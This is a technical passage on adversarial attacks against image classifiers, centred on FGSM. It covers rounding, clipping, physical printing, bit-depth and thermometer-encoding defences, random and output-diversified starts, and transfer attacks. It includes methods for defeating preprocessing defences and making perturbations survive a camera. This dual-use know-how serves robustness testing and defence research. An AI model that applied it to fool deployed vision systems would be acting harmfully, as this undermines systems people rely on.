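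Forgetting to clip overstates the attack's gain, because part of that gain comes from pixel values no real image can have. In the 80% example, the predicted gain is two-thirds larger without clipping. Clipping on the wrong scale is a worse mistake. Pixels standardised with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 run from −2 to 2. Clipping them to between 0 and 1 turns everything darker than mid-grey into mid-grey and removes the brightest quarter of the range, so the network makes errors that have nothing to do with the gradient. Running the attack code with ε = 0 reveals this mistake, because the accuracy should then equal the clean accuracy.

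### Rounding to 8 bits

Saving an attacked image in an ordinary file converts its pixel values to whole numbers. FGSM starts from whole numbers and adds or subtracts ε, so rounding to the nearest level replaces ε with the nearest whole number. Some software truncates instead, dropping everything after the decimal point. If ε is 0.4, a pixel brightened from 100 to 100.4 then goes back to 100, while one darkened from 100 to 99.6 becomes 99.

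| Stated ε, in levels | Change after rounding to nearest | Brightened pixel after truncation | Darkened pixel after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.6 | ±1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.4 | ±1 | +1 | −2 |
| 7.65 (0.03 on a 0–1 scale) | ±8 | +7 | −8 |
| 8 | ±8 | +8 | −8 |

In an 8-bit image, rounding to the nearest pixel level reduces a perturbation of 0.4 levels to 0 and raises one of 0.6 levels to 1, which exceeds the stated limit by two-thirds. A perturbation of 0.03 on a [0, 1] scale also grows slightly, because it equals 7.65 levels and rounds to 8. Rounding doesn't change a perturbation that is a whole number of levels, such as 8/255.

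Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, measured the effect of rounding to 8 bits on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They attacked ResNet-18, an undefended classifier with 84.1% clean accuracy, and looked for the smallest FGSM budget ε that changed each answer. Without rounding, the success rate rose gradually as ε went from 0 to 1 level. With rounding, the attack failed almost completely below half a level and succeeded on almost every image above it. Changing each pixel by one level was enough to fool this network, so rounding distorted the results over almost the entire range of budgets in which the success rate was rising.

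Rounding affects attacks more when they produce fractional changes. Bonnet and colleagues model such an attack as a change in a random direction. When its root-mean-square size is below about 0.28 levels, most values round back to the original and the change shrinks. Rounding preserves larger changes but adds a small independent error with a mean square of 1/12 of a squared level. For FGSM with ε = 8, the mean square of the change is 64, so an error of that size would add only about 0.1%.

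Random starts and iterative attacks usually produce fractional values, but not always. Lin and colleagues describe a random start that moves every value up or down by ε/2, followed by a gradient step of ε/2. The two moves either add up to ε or cancel, so a whole-number ε still gives whole numbers. Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method moves each pixel by one level per step, which also keeps the values whole.

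Rounding most reduces the success of attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Such an attack stops just across the boundary between two classes, and *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding sometimes pushes the image back over it. In the same experiments, rounding made almost no difference to the results when perturbations were large.

Zhu and colleagues compared ways of rounding on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but did not test single-step FGSM. The table gives the share of attacked ImageNet images that Inception v3 still misclassified after rounding. It covers iterative FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change. The last column is for a method that rounds each value up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

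| Attack | Nearest level | Truncated | Always up | Guided by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 86.2% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 100% |
| PGD | 96.1% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 24.6% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 96.3% |

Truncation probably preserves the Carlini–Wagner attack because it enlarges part of the perturbation. Rounding to the nearest level erases any change smaller than half a level, whereas truncation turns even the slightest darkening into a drop of one full level, so its higher success rate comes with a larger perturbation.

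The losses for iterative FGSM and PGD are harder to explain. If the limit of 0.3 meant 77 levels, a rounding error of at most half a level should hardly affect an attack that perturbed pixels by the full limit. Perhaps many of the attacked images were only just across a class boundary.

Bonnet and colleagues also devised a guided rounding method that chooses between the two nearest levels for each pixel by weighing the size of the total change against its effect on the classification. A single weight λ sets this balance for the whole image. Increasing λ favours levels that harm the classification over levels close to the original image. The method searches for the smallest λ that still fools the network, which took at most 18 forward passes in their tests.

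With this method, FGSM exceeded a 90% success rate against ResNet-50 at a root-mean-square change of 0.5 levels, whereas ordinary FGSM needed more than one level. A root-mean-square change of 0.5 can mean that a quarter of the values moved by one level and the rest did not change. Because ε measures the largest change to any value, the perturbation in that case has a size of 1 on the ε scale.

A test should include rounding if the attacker has to submit an image file. Bonnet and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer-vision conferences in 2019 and found that 88% produced outputs that were not valid digital images. They object that an attacker can feed fractional values to a private copy of the network but must send the real system a file. A defender could block most published attacks by checking whether the input consists of whole levels. It is still reasonable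 to leave the values unrounded when studying how a network behaves throughout the box around an image. For a claim about uploaded images, the tester should save the file, reload it, and measure the success rate and the largest change on the reloaded version.

### Printing, photographing and compressing

A camera changes an image far more than rounding does. To test whether FGSM still works after such changes, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked ImageNet images on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone, and cropped the photos automatically. They then classified the cropped photos with Inception v3, the network they had used to compute the attacks. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each combination of attack and ε.

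The main measure is the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after they are photographed. An adversarial image is successful if the network misclassifies it but classifies the clean original correctly.

| ε, in levels | FGSM | Iterative, away from the true label | Iterative, towards the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
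| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

FGSM's perturbations survived printing and photography best at every size tested. At ε = 16, this reversed the usual ranking of the attacks. On the digital files, the network correctly classified 36.3% of the FGSM images and only 1.0% of those from the iterative least-likely-class attack. On the photographs, it correctly classified 36.4% of the FGSM images and 60.0% of the least-likely-class images. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

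A second experiment supports this explanation. Kurakin and colleagues selected images for which the digital attack had produced a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence. At ε = 16, the destruction rate for FGSM fell to 5.1%, but the rates for the two iterative attacks rose to 60.0% and 87.5%. High confidence on the digital file was therefore a poor sign that an iterative attack would survive. Each test used about a hundred images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the gap between FGSM and the iterative attacks is much larger.

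Kurakin and colleagues also applied simpler changes to 1,000 images attacked at ε = 16. Altering brightness or contrast stopped fewer than 5% of the FGSM images from fooling the classifier. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression had more effect, stopping up to 80–90% of the images from iterative attacks. No transformation stopped every adversarial image, and the FGSM images were again the least affected.

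JPEG compression also rounds values, converting each 8-by-8 block of pixels into frequency coefficients and rounding each coefficient to a multiple of a chosen step. According to *Feature Distillation* (2018), a step larger than the attack's contribution to a coefficient can ideally remove that contribution. But if the contribution pushes the coefficient past a rounding boundary, rounding can produce an error larger than the original perturbation.

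Kurakin and colleagues did not try to make their attacks robust to the camera. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the printing experiment with a newer phone and ResNet-50, and adapted the attack to the camera. They used a straight-through estimator, which uses the real printed and photographed image in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if printing and photography left the image unchanged. For FGSM, this means taking the gradient at a photograph of the printed clean image and adding its signs to the digital file. The network classified five of the six clean images correctly, both on screen and on paper. The table shows how many of the six it classified correctly under FGSM.

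| ε, in levels | Ordinary FGSM, digital file | Ordinary FGSM, photograph | FGSM with gradient taken at the photograph, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When PGD used a new printout and photograph at every step, the classifier got all six images wrong at ε = 4 and above. Six images are too few to estimate a success rate, but the experiment shows that a camera can fail as a defence even when ordinary FGSM images rarely succeed against it. Xu and colleagues reason that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, so the estimated gradient sign should be right. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when imperfect cropping misaligns the pixels.

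### Coarser rounding as a defence

If rounding to 256 levels removes very small perturbations, rounding to fewer levels might remove larger ones. This defence, bit-depth reduction, stores each value with fewer bits before passing it to the network. Its effect depends on where the clean values lie.

Let Δ be the spacing between the remaining levels, with a rounding boundary halfway between each pair. An attack raises a value by ε, which is smaller than Δ. The rounded value changes only if the original lay less than ε below a boundary. For evenly spread values, the probability of this is ε/Δ. A value that crosses the boundary moves by the full spacing Δ, so the average shift is

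(ε/Δ) × Δ = ε

A defence that rounds each colour value to 4 bits leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. After rounding, an FGSM step of 8 leaves 53% of the values unchanged and moves the other 47% by 17, so the average change is still about 8, the same as without the defence.

Rounding does not protect a linear classifier on average. In the earlier example, with 3,072 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.01, FGSM still shifts the score by about 0.96. If the values cross rounding boundaries independently, rounding adds random variation with a standard deviation of only about 0.02. Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020) similarly point out in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* that low-magnitude noise can carry over into the most significant bits. For example, all eight bits of a pixel change when it goes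 from 127 to 128.

If every pixel in an image is 0 or 1, rounding to one bit removes any perturbation smaller than 0.5, because the only rounding boundary is at 0.5. But real MNIST digits also have grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can push any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 across that boundary, so that it rounds to white instead of black or the reverse.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017), the best-known test of this defence, reduced MNIST to one bit and colour images to as few as four bits per channel. The method flags an input as adversarial if the network's predictions on the original and reduced images differ too much. The MNIST results fit the derivation, since one-bit images look almost the same as the originals and the reduction mitigates several kinds of attack. However, the paper also reports that four bits mitigated many adversarial colour images while preserving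 accuracy on clean ones, whereas the derivation predicts no change in the average shift for evenly spread values.

Two differences may explain the discrepancy. The derivation concerns the average shift of a linear score, and a deep network can respond differently to many small changes than to fewer large ones. Some attacks also leave an image so close to a class boundary that almost any disturbance, including 8-bit rounding, restores the right answer. The budgets were also small. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) gives the original ε for iterative FGSM as 0.3 on MNIST and 0.008, only two levels, on CIFAR-10.

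*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) compares simple and varied images more directly. Its detector used two rounding intervals for low-entropy images, whose values are concentrated on a few levels, and up to six for high-entropy images. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, was 85.80% on high-entropy images and 95.68% on the rest. The derivation predicts a gap in this direction, but clean photographs also lose more detail when rounded, which makes detection harder too.

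The *Feature Squeezing Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* slides call the method effective against a "static adversary", but an attacker who knows about the rounding can adapt. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes an attack built to survive colour-depth reduction, which produced adversarial MNIST images for depths from 1 to 7 bits and adversarial CIFAR-10 images for 3 bits. Addepalli and colleagues report that this work also defeated the complete detector. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing* more simply strengthened existing attacks, partly by raising ε. The limit for ε on MNIST is 0.5, where an attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey and no classifier could recognise the digit.

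Thermometer encoding rounds each pixel value and presents it to the network as a row of binary inputs, one per threshold. An input is on if its threshold lies below the pixel's value. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 1, 1, 0, 0. The encoding is meant to stop the network from responding linearly to brightness, since the network can learn a separate weight for each threshold.

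As before, if the thresholds are spaced Δ apart and the values are evenly spread, a shift of ε flips one of these binary inputs with probability ε/Δ, and the flipped input changes by its full range. The shift flips no input when a value is far from every threshold, as in a near-binary image, but photographs contain many values close to a threshold.

Both defences can also make FGSM fail even when the network is not robust. A rounding step is flat between its boundaries, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. If the tester computes the gradient through this step, every entry is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The resulting success rate of 0% is a case of gradient masking. For a meaningful test, the tester takes the gradient at the rounded image and uses the straight-through estimator to pass it back to the original pixels.

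Athalye and colleagues used this kind of substitute gradient in 2018 against defences that preprocess the input. Addepalli and colleagues list bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression among the methods that Athalye's group broke. The group also broke thermometer encoding in the same work.

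## Producing several adversarial inputs from one starting point

FGSM involves no random choices, so repeated runs with the same image, label, network and ε produce the same gradient and therefore the same adversarial input. Hardware can introduce tiny differences in the gradient, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time and round the total differently. These differences can only reverse the sign of a derivative that is almost zero, which hardly affects the predicted rise in the loss.

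*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) ran a random search 1,000 times on each image, and the successful perturbations varied from run to run. To get such variety from FGSM, an attacker has to change something that determines the gradient.

### One corner of the box

Changing ε produces different images, but they all lie on one straight line from the original. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, added the same gradient-sign pattern to an MNIST image of a 1 at three sizes. The network classified the image correctly at ε = 0.05, but as a 7 at 0.1 and an 8 at 0.2. An attacker could count the last two as separate successes, although both test the network in the same direction.

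The box of allowed changes has 2ⁿ corners, one for each way of assigning a plus or minus sign to the n input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the number of corners has 925 digits. FGSM produces only one of these corners, provided no derivative is exactly zero.

Many other corners are nearly as good in the linear approximation. Reversing the sign for one pixel lowers the predicted gain by 2ε times the size of that pixel's derivative. If all the derivatives have the same size, reversing 10% of the signs keeps 80% of the gain, and there are more than 10⁴³⁰ ways to choose which 10% to reverse.

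Real gradients are often larger at some pixels than at others, so an attacker can vary the perturbation while losing less of the predicted gain. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with handwritten letters, leaving 85% of the pixels unchanged reduced the predicted gain by at most about a tenth. Giving those pixels random signs instead would reduce it by no more than that on average. Two perturbations made this way would differ in about 42% of their signs, and both could come from the same gradient computation.

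### Measuring variety

If two sign patterns differ in a share q of the n inputs, the two adversarial images are 2ε apart in each of those qn inputs and equal everywhere else. The Euclidean distance between them is therefore

2ε√(qn)

For q = 0.1, n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this distance is about 1.1. Two patterns chosen by coin flips differ in about half their signs and are about 2.5 apart. Opposite corners of the box are 3.5 apart.

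*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the share q, which it calls the sign change ratio, to compare each candidate pattern with a starting pattern. For a whole set of patterns, it averages the cosine similarity over all pairs. The cosine similarity of one pair is 1 − 2q, so it is 1 for identical patterns, 0.8 for q = 0.1 and 0 for patterns that differ in half their signs. Neither measure depends on ε or the number of pixels, so both are easier to compare across experiments than the distance.

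Many adversarial examples can differ from each other and still vary in only a few directions. *PubDef* (2023) checks for this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. It measures how much of the variation among 264 adversarial versions of one test image, computed on various networks, the leading components explain. If a few components explain most of it, the examples lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

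All these measures concern the input. Two very different perturbations can have the same effect on a network's output, so a test of variety should also compare outputs, for instance by measuring the distance between the logits or counting the different wrong labels.

### Random starts

The most common way to vary a single-step attack is to move the image at random before computing the gradient. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, a software library of attacks, gives formulas for two versions. R+FGSM spends part of the budget, α, on random signs and the rest on the gradient step:

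x₀ = x + α · sign(z)

x′ = x₀ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x₀, y))

Here z is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, so each input value has an equal chance of moving up or down by α. The other version starts from a uniformly random point in the box:

x₀ = x + u

x′ = clip(x₀ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x₀, y)))

Each entry of u is a random number between −ε and ε, and the clipping limits the total change to ε. Kim's example uses ε = 8/255 and a step of α = 10/255. Both versions also need clipping to the valid pixel range.

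*Batch-in-Batch* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a later variant, N-FGSM, which draws the start from a larger range, −kε to kε, takes a step of ε and does not clip the result to the budget. With the usual setting of k = 2, a pixel can move by up to 3ε. N-FGSM is a training method, and its outputs would exceed the limit in a test at ε.

A random start changes the image even when it doesn't change the gradient's signs. The table shows how much of FGSM's predicted gain each attack keeps on average, and the typical distance between two runs, for n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255. These values assume that the signs are the same at every starting point and don't account for the limits of the pixel range.

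| Attack | Predicted gain, relative to FGSM | Distance between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 0 |
| R+FGSM, α = ε/2 | 50% | 1.23 |
| Uniform start, step of ε | 75% | 0.79 |
| Uniform start, step of 1.25ε | 86% | 0.55 |
| Uniform start, step of 2ε | 100% | 0 |
| N-FGSM, k = 2, not clipped to ε | 100% | 2.84 |

Within the budget, making the attacks more varied also makes them weaker. In R+FGSM with α = ε/2, the random move and the gradient step cancel for half of the pixels, so the attack keeps only half of the predicted gain. With a uniform start and a step of 1.25ε, about 63% of the pixels reach the same limit as in plain FGSM, and the rest move in the same direction but less far. Two images made this way are only as far apart as two sign patterns that differ in 2.5% of their entries. A step of 2ε takes every pixel to the limit wherever it started, so every run ends at the FGSM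 corner.

The table is consistent with *SORA*, which attributes the benefit of random starts in adversarial training to variation in the size of the perturbation. In this calculation, the gradient step points the same way in every run and only the sizes of the pixel changes vary, so repeated runs do not test new adversarial directions.

Spreading the starting points more evenly helps a little. Wu and colleagues generate m starting points at once by dividing each pixel's range into m equal slices and randomly assigning a different slice to each starting point, separately for each pixel. For three starting points, this raises the typical distance between them from 1.42 to 1.71 in the example above. They also found that the losses of the resulting adversarial inputs varied more than with independent starting points. When they used the method in single-step adversarial training at ε = 16/255,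 robust accuracy rose only from 28.9% to 29.1%.

### When the signs depend on the start

Whether a random start changes the gradient's signs depends on the shape of the loss. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Write wⱼ for the weights of class j in that region and pⱼ for the network's confidence in it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

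∇ₓJ = Σ pⱼ(wⱼ − w_y)

where the sum covers every class j except the true class y. With two classes there is only one term, and pⱼ is a positive number that multiplies the whole gradient. Moving to another point in the region changes pⱼ and therefore the gradient's length, but every sign stays the same. If all the random starts lie in that region, they all give the same sign pattern.

With three or more classes, the signs can change even inside one region, because the confidences determine how much each wrong class contributes. Suppose that for one pixel the weight difference is +2 for class B and −3 for class C. If the network's confidence is 0.3 in B and 0.1 in C, the derivative is 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, and the attack brightens the pixel. At another starting point, where both confidences are 0.2, the derivative is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the attack darkens the pixel. This matters most when several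 wrong classes are about equally likely. If one is much more likely than the others, the sum behaves almost as it does with two classes.

Starting points in different linear regions can also have different gradients. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that even short lines from a clean image cross many regions, so random starts on a real network will usually be in different regions. But crossing a boundary may not reverse many gradient signs. The tester can measure q by computing the gradient at two or more starts and comparing the signs. If q is close to zero, additional starts will add little. Wu and colleagues observed a related effect when they generated four adversarial inputs per image. The losses varied less from start to start on networks trained with one of their selection methods, which they took as a sign of smoother loss surfaces.

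### Changing the target or the loss

Changing the target class changes the gradient at the clean image, so one image can give several adversarial inputs without a random start. A network with C classes allows C − 1 targeted attacks on each correctly classified image, plus the ordinary attack on the true label. That makes up to ten sign patterns per image for MNIST or CIFAR-10 and up to a thousand for ImageNet. With only two classes, the targeted and ordinary attacks produce the same image, because pushing it towards the wrong class is the same as pushing it away from the right one.

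Many of the targeted patterns may fail. Wei and colleagues ran single-step targeted attacks on an image of a 1 with ε between 0.1 and 0.4. The network classified the image as the target digit for four of the nine possible targets: 8 at ε = 0.1, 7 at 0.15, and 2 and 3 at 0.3. It never classified the image as 0, 4, 5, 6 or 9. The failed patterns still vary the test, because an image that misses its target can cause a different error.

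The ordinary attack produces some misclassifications much more often than others. Wei and colleagues found that at ε = 0.2, 52% of all test images of a 1 were classified as an 8, and 69% of images of a 0 as a 5. A test set of such images would contain many examples of a few misclassifications and almost none of others. Adding targeted attacks can supply some of the missing ones.

Changing the loss can also give a new sign pattern. The margin loss is the largest wrong logit minus the true logit. Inside a linear region, its gradient is wₖ − w_y, where k is the strongest wrong class, whereas the cross-entropy gradient combines the weights of all the wrong classes. The signs of the two gradients can therefore differ when several wrong classes contribute substantially. Switching losses produces duplicates if there are only two classes or one wrong class dominates.

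### Output-diversified starts

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, argue that random changes to the pixels may barely affect the network's output. Their alternative, output-diversified sampling, picks a random direction in the space of logits and moves the image so that the logits change in that direction. It draws one random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and computes the gradient of the weighted sum of the logits. To generate starting points for a maximum-norm attack, it then takes a step along the signs of this gradient:

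x₁ = clip(x₀ + η · sign(∇ₓ(w · f(x₀))))

Here x₀ is a uniformly random starting point, f(x₀) is the list of logits, w is the list of random weights, and η is the step size, which Tashiro and colleagues usually set to ε. They take two such steps with the same weights, then run the attack from the resulting point. Each new start uses new weights. The two initial steps need no label because only the attack that follows is meant to cause an error.

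To measure the variety, they adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network and generated ten starting points for each of 100 images, all within ε = 8/255. They then averaged the distance between the logits of pairs of starting points for the same image.

| Method for generating starting points | Mean distance between logits |
|---|---|
| Uniform random start | 0.38 |
| Uniform random start and two PGD steps | 0.43 |
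| Uniform random start and two output-diversified steps | 6.41 |

Uniform starts differ in thousands of pixel values but produce almost the same logits. The two PGD steps use as many gradients as the output-diversified steps but add almost no variety, probably because they push every start towards a higher loss in much the same way. These figures come from one robust network, which was trained to be less sensitive to small changes. Uniform starts may produce more varied outputs on an undefended network.

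The additional variety also made the attacks stronger. Tashiro and colleagues attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences at ε = 8/255. With uniform starts, going from one PGD run to twenty lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Switching the twenty runs to output-diversified starts, with the same total number of gradient steps, lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17.0 points. For the defence with the largest difference, accuracy was 59.7% after one run, 56.5% after twenty uniform starts and 39.5% after twenty output-diversified starts.

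These tests used PGD, an iterative attack that can correct a bad starting point. A single gradient step has less chance to do so, and even with PGD the first output-diversified run was sometimes worse than an ordinary one. The method also needs more computation than a random start. Two diversifying steps followed by FGSM take three gradient computations, so the combination is no longer a single-step attack. *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2020) used similar starts with FGSM during training. Training time on CIFAR-10 rose from about 26 minutes to 41 with one diversifying step and 55 with two.

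### Changing the network or the image

Some networks make random choices while processing an image, for example by switching off a random set of units (dropout). The gradient then differs from run to run, and so does the FGSM image. A strong attack on such a network averages several gradients before taking the signs, as Kim describes for a version of PGD. Averaging removes much of the randomness, so it makes the attack stronger but less varied. If FGSM gives noticeably different results on a network that should not be random, the tester may have left it in training mode, in which dropout is active.

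A different network also gives a different gradient for the same image, but the resulting transfer attack may fail on the network under test.

Starting from a different clean image gives the most useful variety, because it tests the network on new content as well as a new perturbation direction. When Wei and colleagues attacked another image of a 1 at ε = 0.2, the network still classified it as a 1, although the same attack had made it misclassify their earlier image.

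### How many adversarial directions exist

An image can have many adversarial directions at right angles to one another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) derives how many there can be when the loss is linear and the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited. Suppose an attack succeeds if it raises the loss by at least a share α of the largest increase possible within that limit. A direction then works if the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least α. For directions at right angles, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² directions can work. The paper shows that this number is achievable, once rounded down to a whole number and capped at the number of input values. If a fifth of the largest increase is enough, there can be 25 such directions.

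They used this construction on MNIST with perturbations of Euclidean length 5, the length of an FGSM step with ε of about 0.18. On a fully connected network, they found an average of 44 successful directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. Random combinations of the directions for one image, scaled to length 5, fooled the network 99% of the time. On a convolutional network, they found 15 directions, and random combinations succeeded 80% of the time. The adversarial inputs therefore fill a region with many dimensions, while changing ε in FGSM only produces inputs along one line through that region.

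A few random directions are unlikely to align closely with the gradient. According to *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space typically contains a direction whose cosine with the gradient is about √(k/d). For a CIFAR-10 image, this cosine is about 0.02 for a single random direction and about 0.1 for a random subspace of 31 dimensions. Tramèr and colleagues succeed with a few dozen directions because they build them around the gradient.

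The MNIST counts do not apply directly to FGSM, because they are for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, while FGSM limits the maximum norm. Tramèr and colleagues left the equivalent construction for the maximum norm as an open problem.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured adversarial directions on CIFAR-10 without assuming that the loss is linear. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the decision boundary, where the answer changes, rose fastest over the first few directions and slowly after that. The perturbations became noticeable at around the 20th direction for an adversarially trained network, and only beyond the 50th for a normally trained one.

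They also tested 100 random directions within each subspace. The boundary was usually close in these directions too, although in some cases it was much further away than along the original directions. These distances include only boundary points within the valid pixel range, which were found for at least 40% of the sampled directions for the normally trained network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. They stopped at 50 directions because of computing time, so there may be more directions in which the boundary is close.

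Adversarial training moved the decision boundary further from the image and made it flatter, but in most cases it also increased the number of different wrong classes nearby. Repeated attacks on an adversarially trained network may therefore need larger perturbations but produce more varied errors. Paiton and colleagues used a slow iterative search that limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, so their results show what variety exists but not how much of it a single-step attack can find.

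### Counting examples in test sets and training data

Several adversarial inputs made from one image are not independent pieces of evidence about a network. If the network is easy to fool on that image, most of the variants will probably succeed, and if it is hard to fool, most will probably fail. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between the outcomes for variants of the same image. With N inputs in total and m variants of each image, the results are about as precise as those from

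N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent inputs. Suppose that a tester makes 50 variants of each of 200 images, giving 10,000 inputs, and that ρ = 0.9. The test is then worth about 222 independent inputs. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, not the 0.5 points that 10,000 independent inputs would give. If the variants are exact copies, ρ is 1 and the test is worth 200 inputs, however many copies it contains.

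Additional variants are still useful for finding weaknesses. If an image counts as robust only when none of its variants causes an error, each clean image is one test case, however many variants it has. The share of images fooled at least once is different from the average success rate per attempt. If each of ten attempts has a 30% chance of success, the attack fools the network at least once on 97% of images when the attempts are independent, but on only 30% when they all succeed or fail together.

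Anyone who builds a data set of adversarial inputs, for example to train a detector, should keep all variants of an image together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the test set contains near-copies of training examples, and the detector can score well by recognising the images. Removing duplicates after saving the files also helps, because rounding can make slightly different variants identical.

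In data augmentation, duplicate FGSM examples only give some images more weight in training. Adversarial training partly avoids this because it updates the network between passes through the data. The same clean image then has a different gradient on the next pass, so FGSM can produce a new example from it even without a random start.

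## Using the gradient of a different network

A transfer attack computes the FGSM step on a source network and uses it to attack a target network that performs the same task. Papers often call these the surrogate and the victim. A tester with access to both networks can measure how well the attack transfers, for example from a network to its low-precision copy.

### Two ways to count the errors

The tester computes the adversarial images on the source network, runs them through the target network and counts the mistakes. The plain error rate is the share of all altered images that the target misclassifies. The transfer rate is the same share computed only over images that fooled the source, meaning that the source classified the clean version correctly and the altered version wrongly.

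Kurakin and colleagues measured both rates in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, using 1,000 ImageNet images and ε = 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Two of their four networks were Inception v3 classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the training images. The third was an Inception v3 with a different kind of unit, and the fourth was an Inception v4. The table gives the range over the four sources, then over the twelve pairings of a source with a different target.

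| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate | Plain error rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Basic iterative method | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The attack that fooled the source least often had the highest transfer rate. The plain error rate includes images that the target gets wrong without any attack. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean ImageNet images, so most of the 27–35% error in the last row would occur without the attack. The transfer rate has the same problem to a lesser degree, because only the source has to classify the clean image correctly.

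FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method also depends on the measure. In one direction between the two ordinary Inception v3 networks, FGSM had a transfer rate of 56%, against 46% for the iterative method. After subtracting the 22% of clean errors, FGSM had fooled the source network on about 430 of the 1,000 images and the iterative method on about 560. Multiplying these counts by the transfer rates gives about 240 images that fooled both networks for FGSM and 260 for the iterative method, so the iterative method produced at least as many. The plain error rates, 52% for FGSM and 51% for the iterative method, are consistent with this rough calculation. Over all twelve pairings, FGSM kept a small lead, with an average plain error rate of 51% against 46%.

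An attacker who can submit only a few images would test them on the source network first, and the transfer rate is the chance that an image that fools the source also fools the target. Someone measuring the target's robust accuracy under the transfer attack needs the plain error rate.

FGSM's advantage was much larger when Kurakin and colleagues counted an error only if the true label was missing from the network's top five classes. By this measure, FGSM's transfer rate was 36–51% and the basic iterative method's was 10–18%. Many of the iterative method's transferred errors must therefore have left the true label in the top five.

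### Why the direction carries over

The linear approximation shows how much agreement between the networks an attacker needs. Let g be the source's gradient and h the target's. An FGSM step computed on the source changes the target's loss by about

ε(h₁ · sign(g₁) + h₂ · sign(g₂) + … + hₙ · sign(gₙ))

Each pixel adds to the target's loss if the two gradients have the same sign there and subtracts from it if the signs differ. If all entries of the target's gradient h have the same size and a fraction q of the signs differ, the predicted increase in loss is 1 − 2q times the increase from FGSM using h itself.

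In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs and a budget of 8 levels, FGSM shifted a linear score by 0.96. If the source network's gradient has the right sign for only 60% of the inputs, the shift falls to 0.19, still about eleven times the typical shift from random noise. Fooling the target on an image it classifies correctly with 70% confidence would take a budget of about 35 levels with this transfer attack, compared with about 7 with a direct one. A transfer attack can therefore work when the signs only partly agree, but it needs a larger ε. Consistent with this, Kurakin and colleagues found that doubling ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that fooled the source by less than 1%, but increased the number that also fooled the target by more than 20%.

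To explain why two separately trained networks agree on more than half of the signs, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks all come to resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same training data. In their account, training finds similar weights each time because those weights generalise, so the harmful directions are similar too.

To test this, they attacked a deep maxout network on MNIST and gave the images to two shallow networks, a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. The greater agreement with the linear classifier supports the hypothesis, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain every transferred error. Networks without similar weights would also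 sometimes agree, because certain digits are easy to confuse. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, 69% of attacked 0s became 5s, so two networks could often agree on the wrong digit just because a 0 is closer to a 5 than to most other digits.

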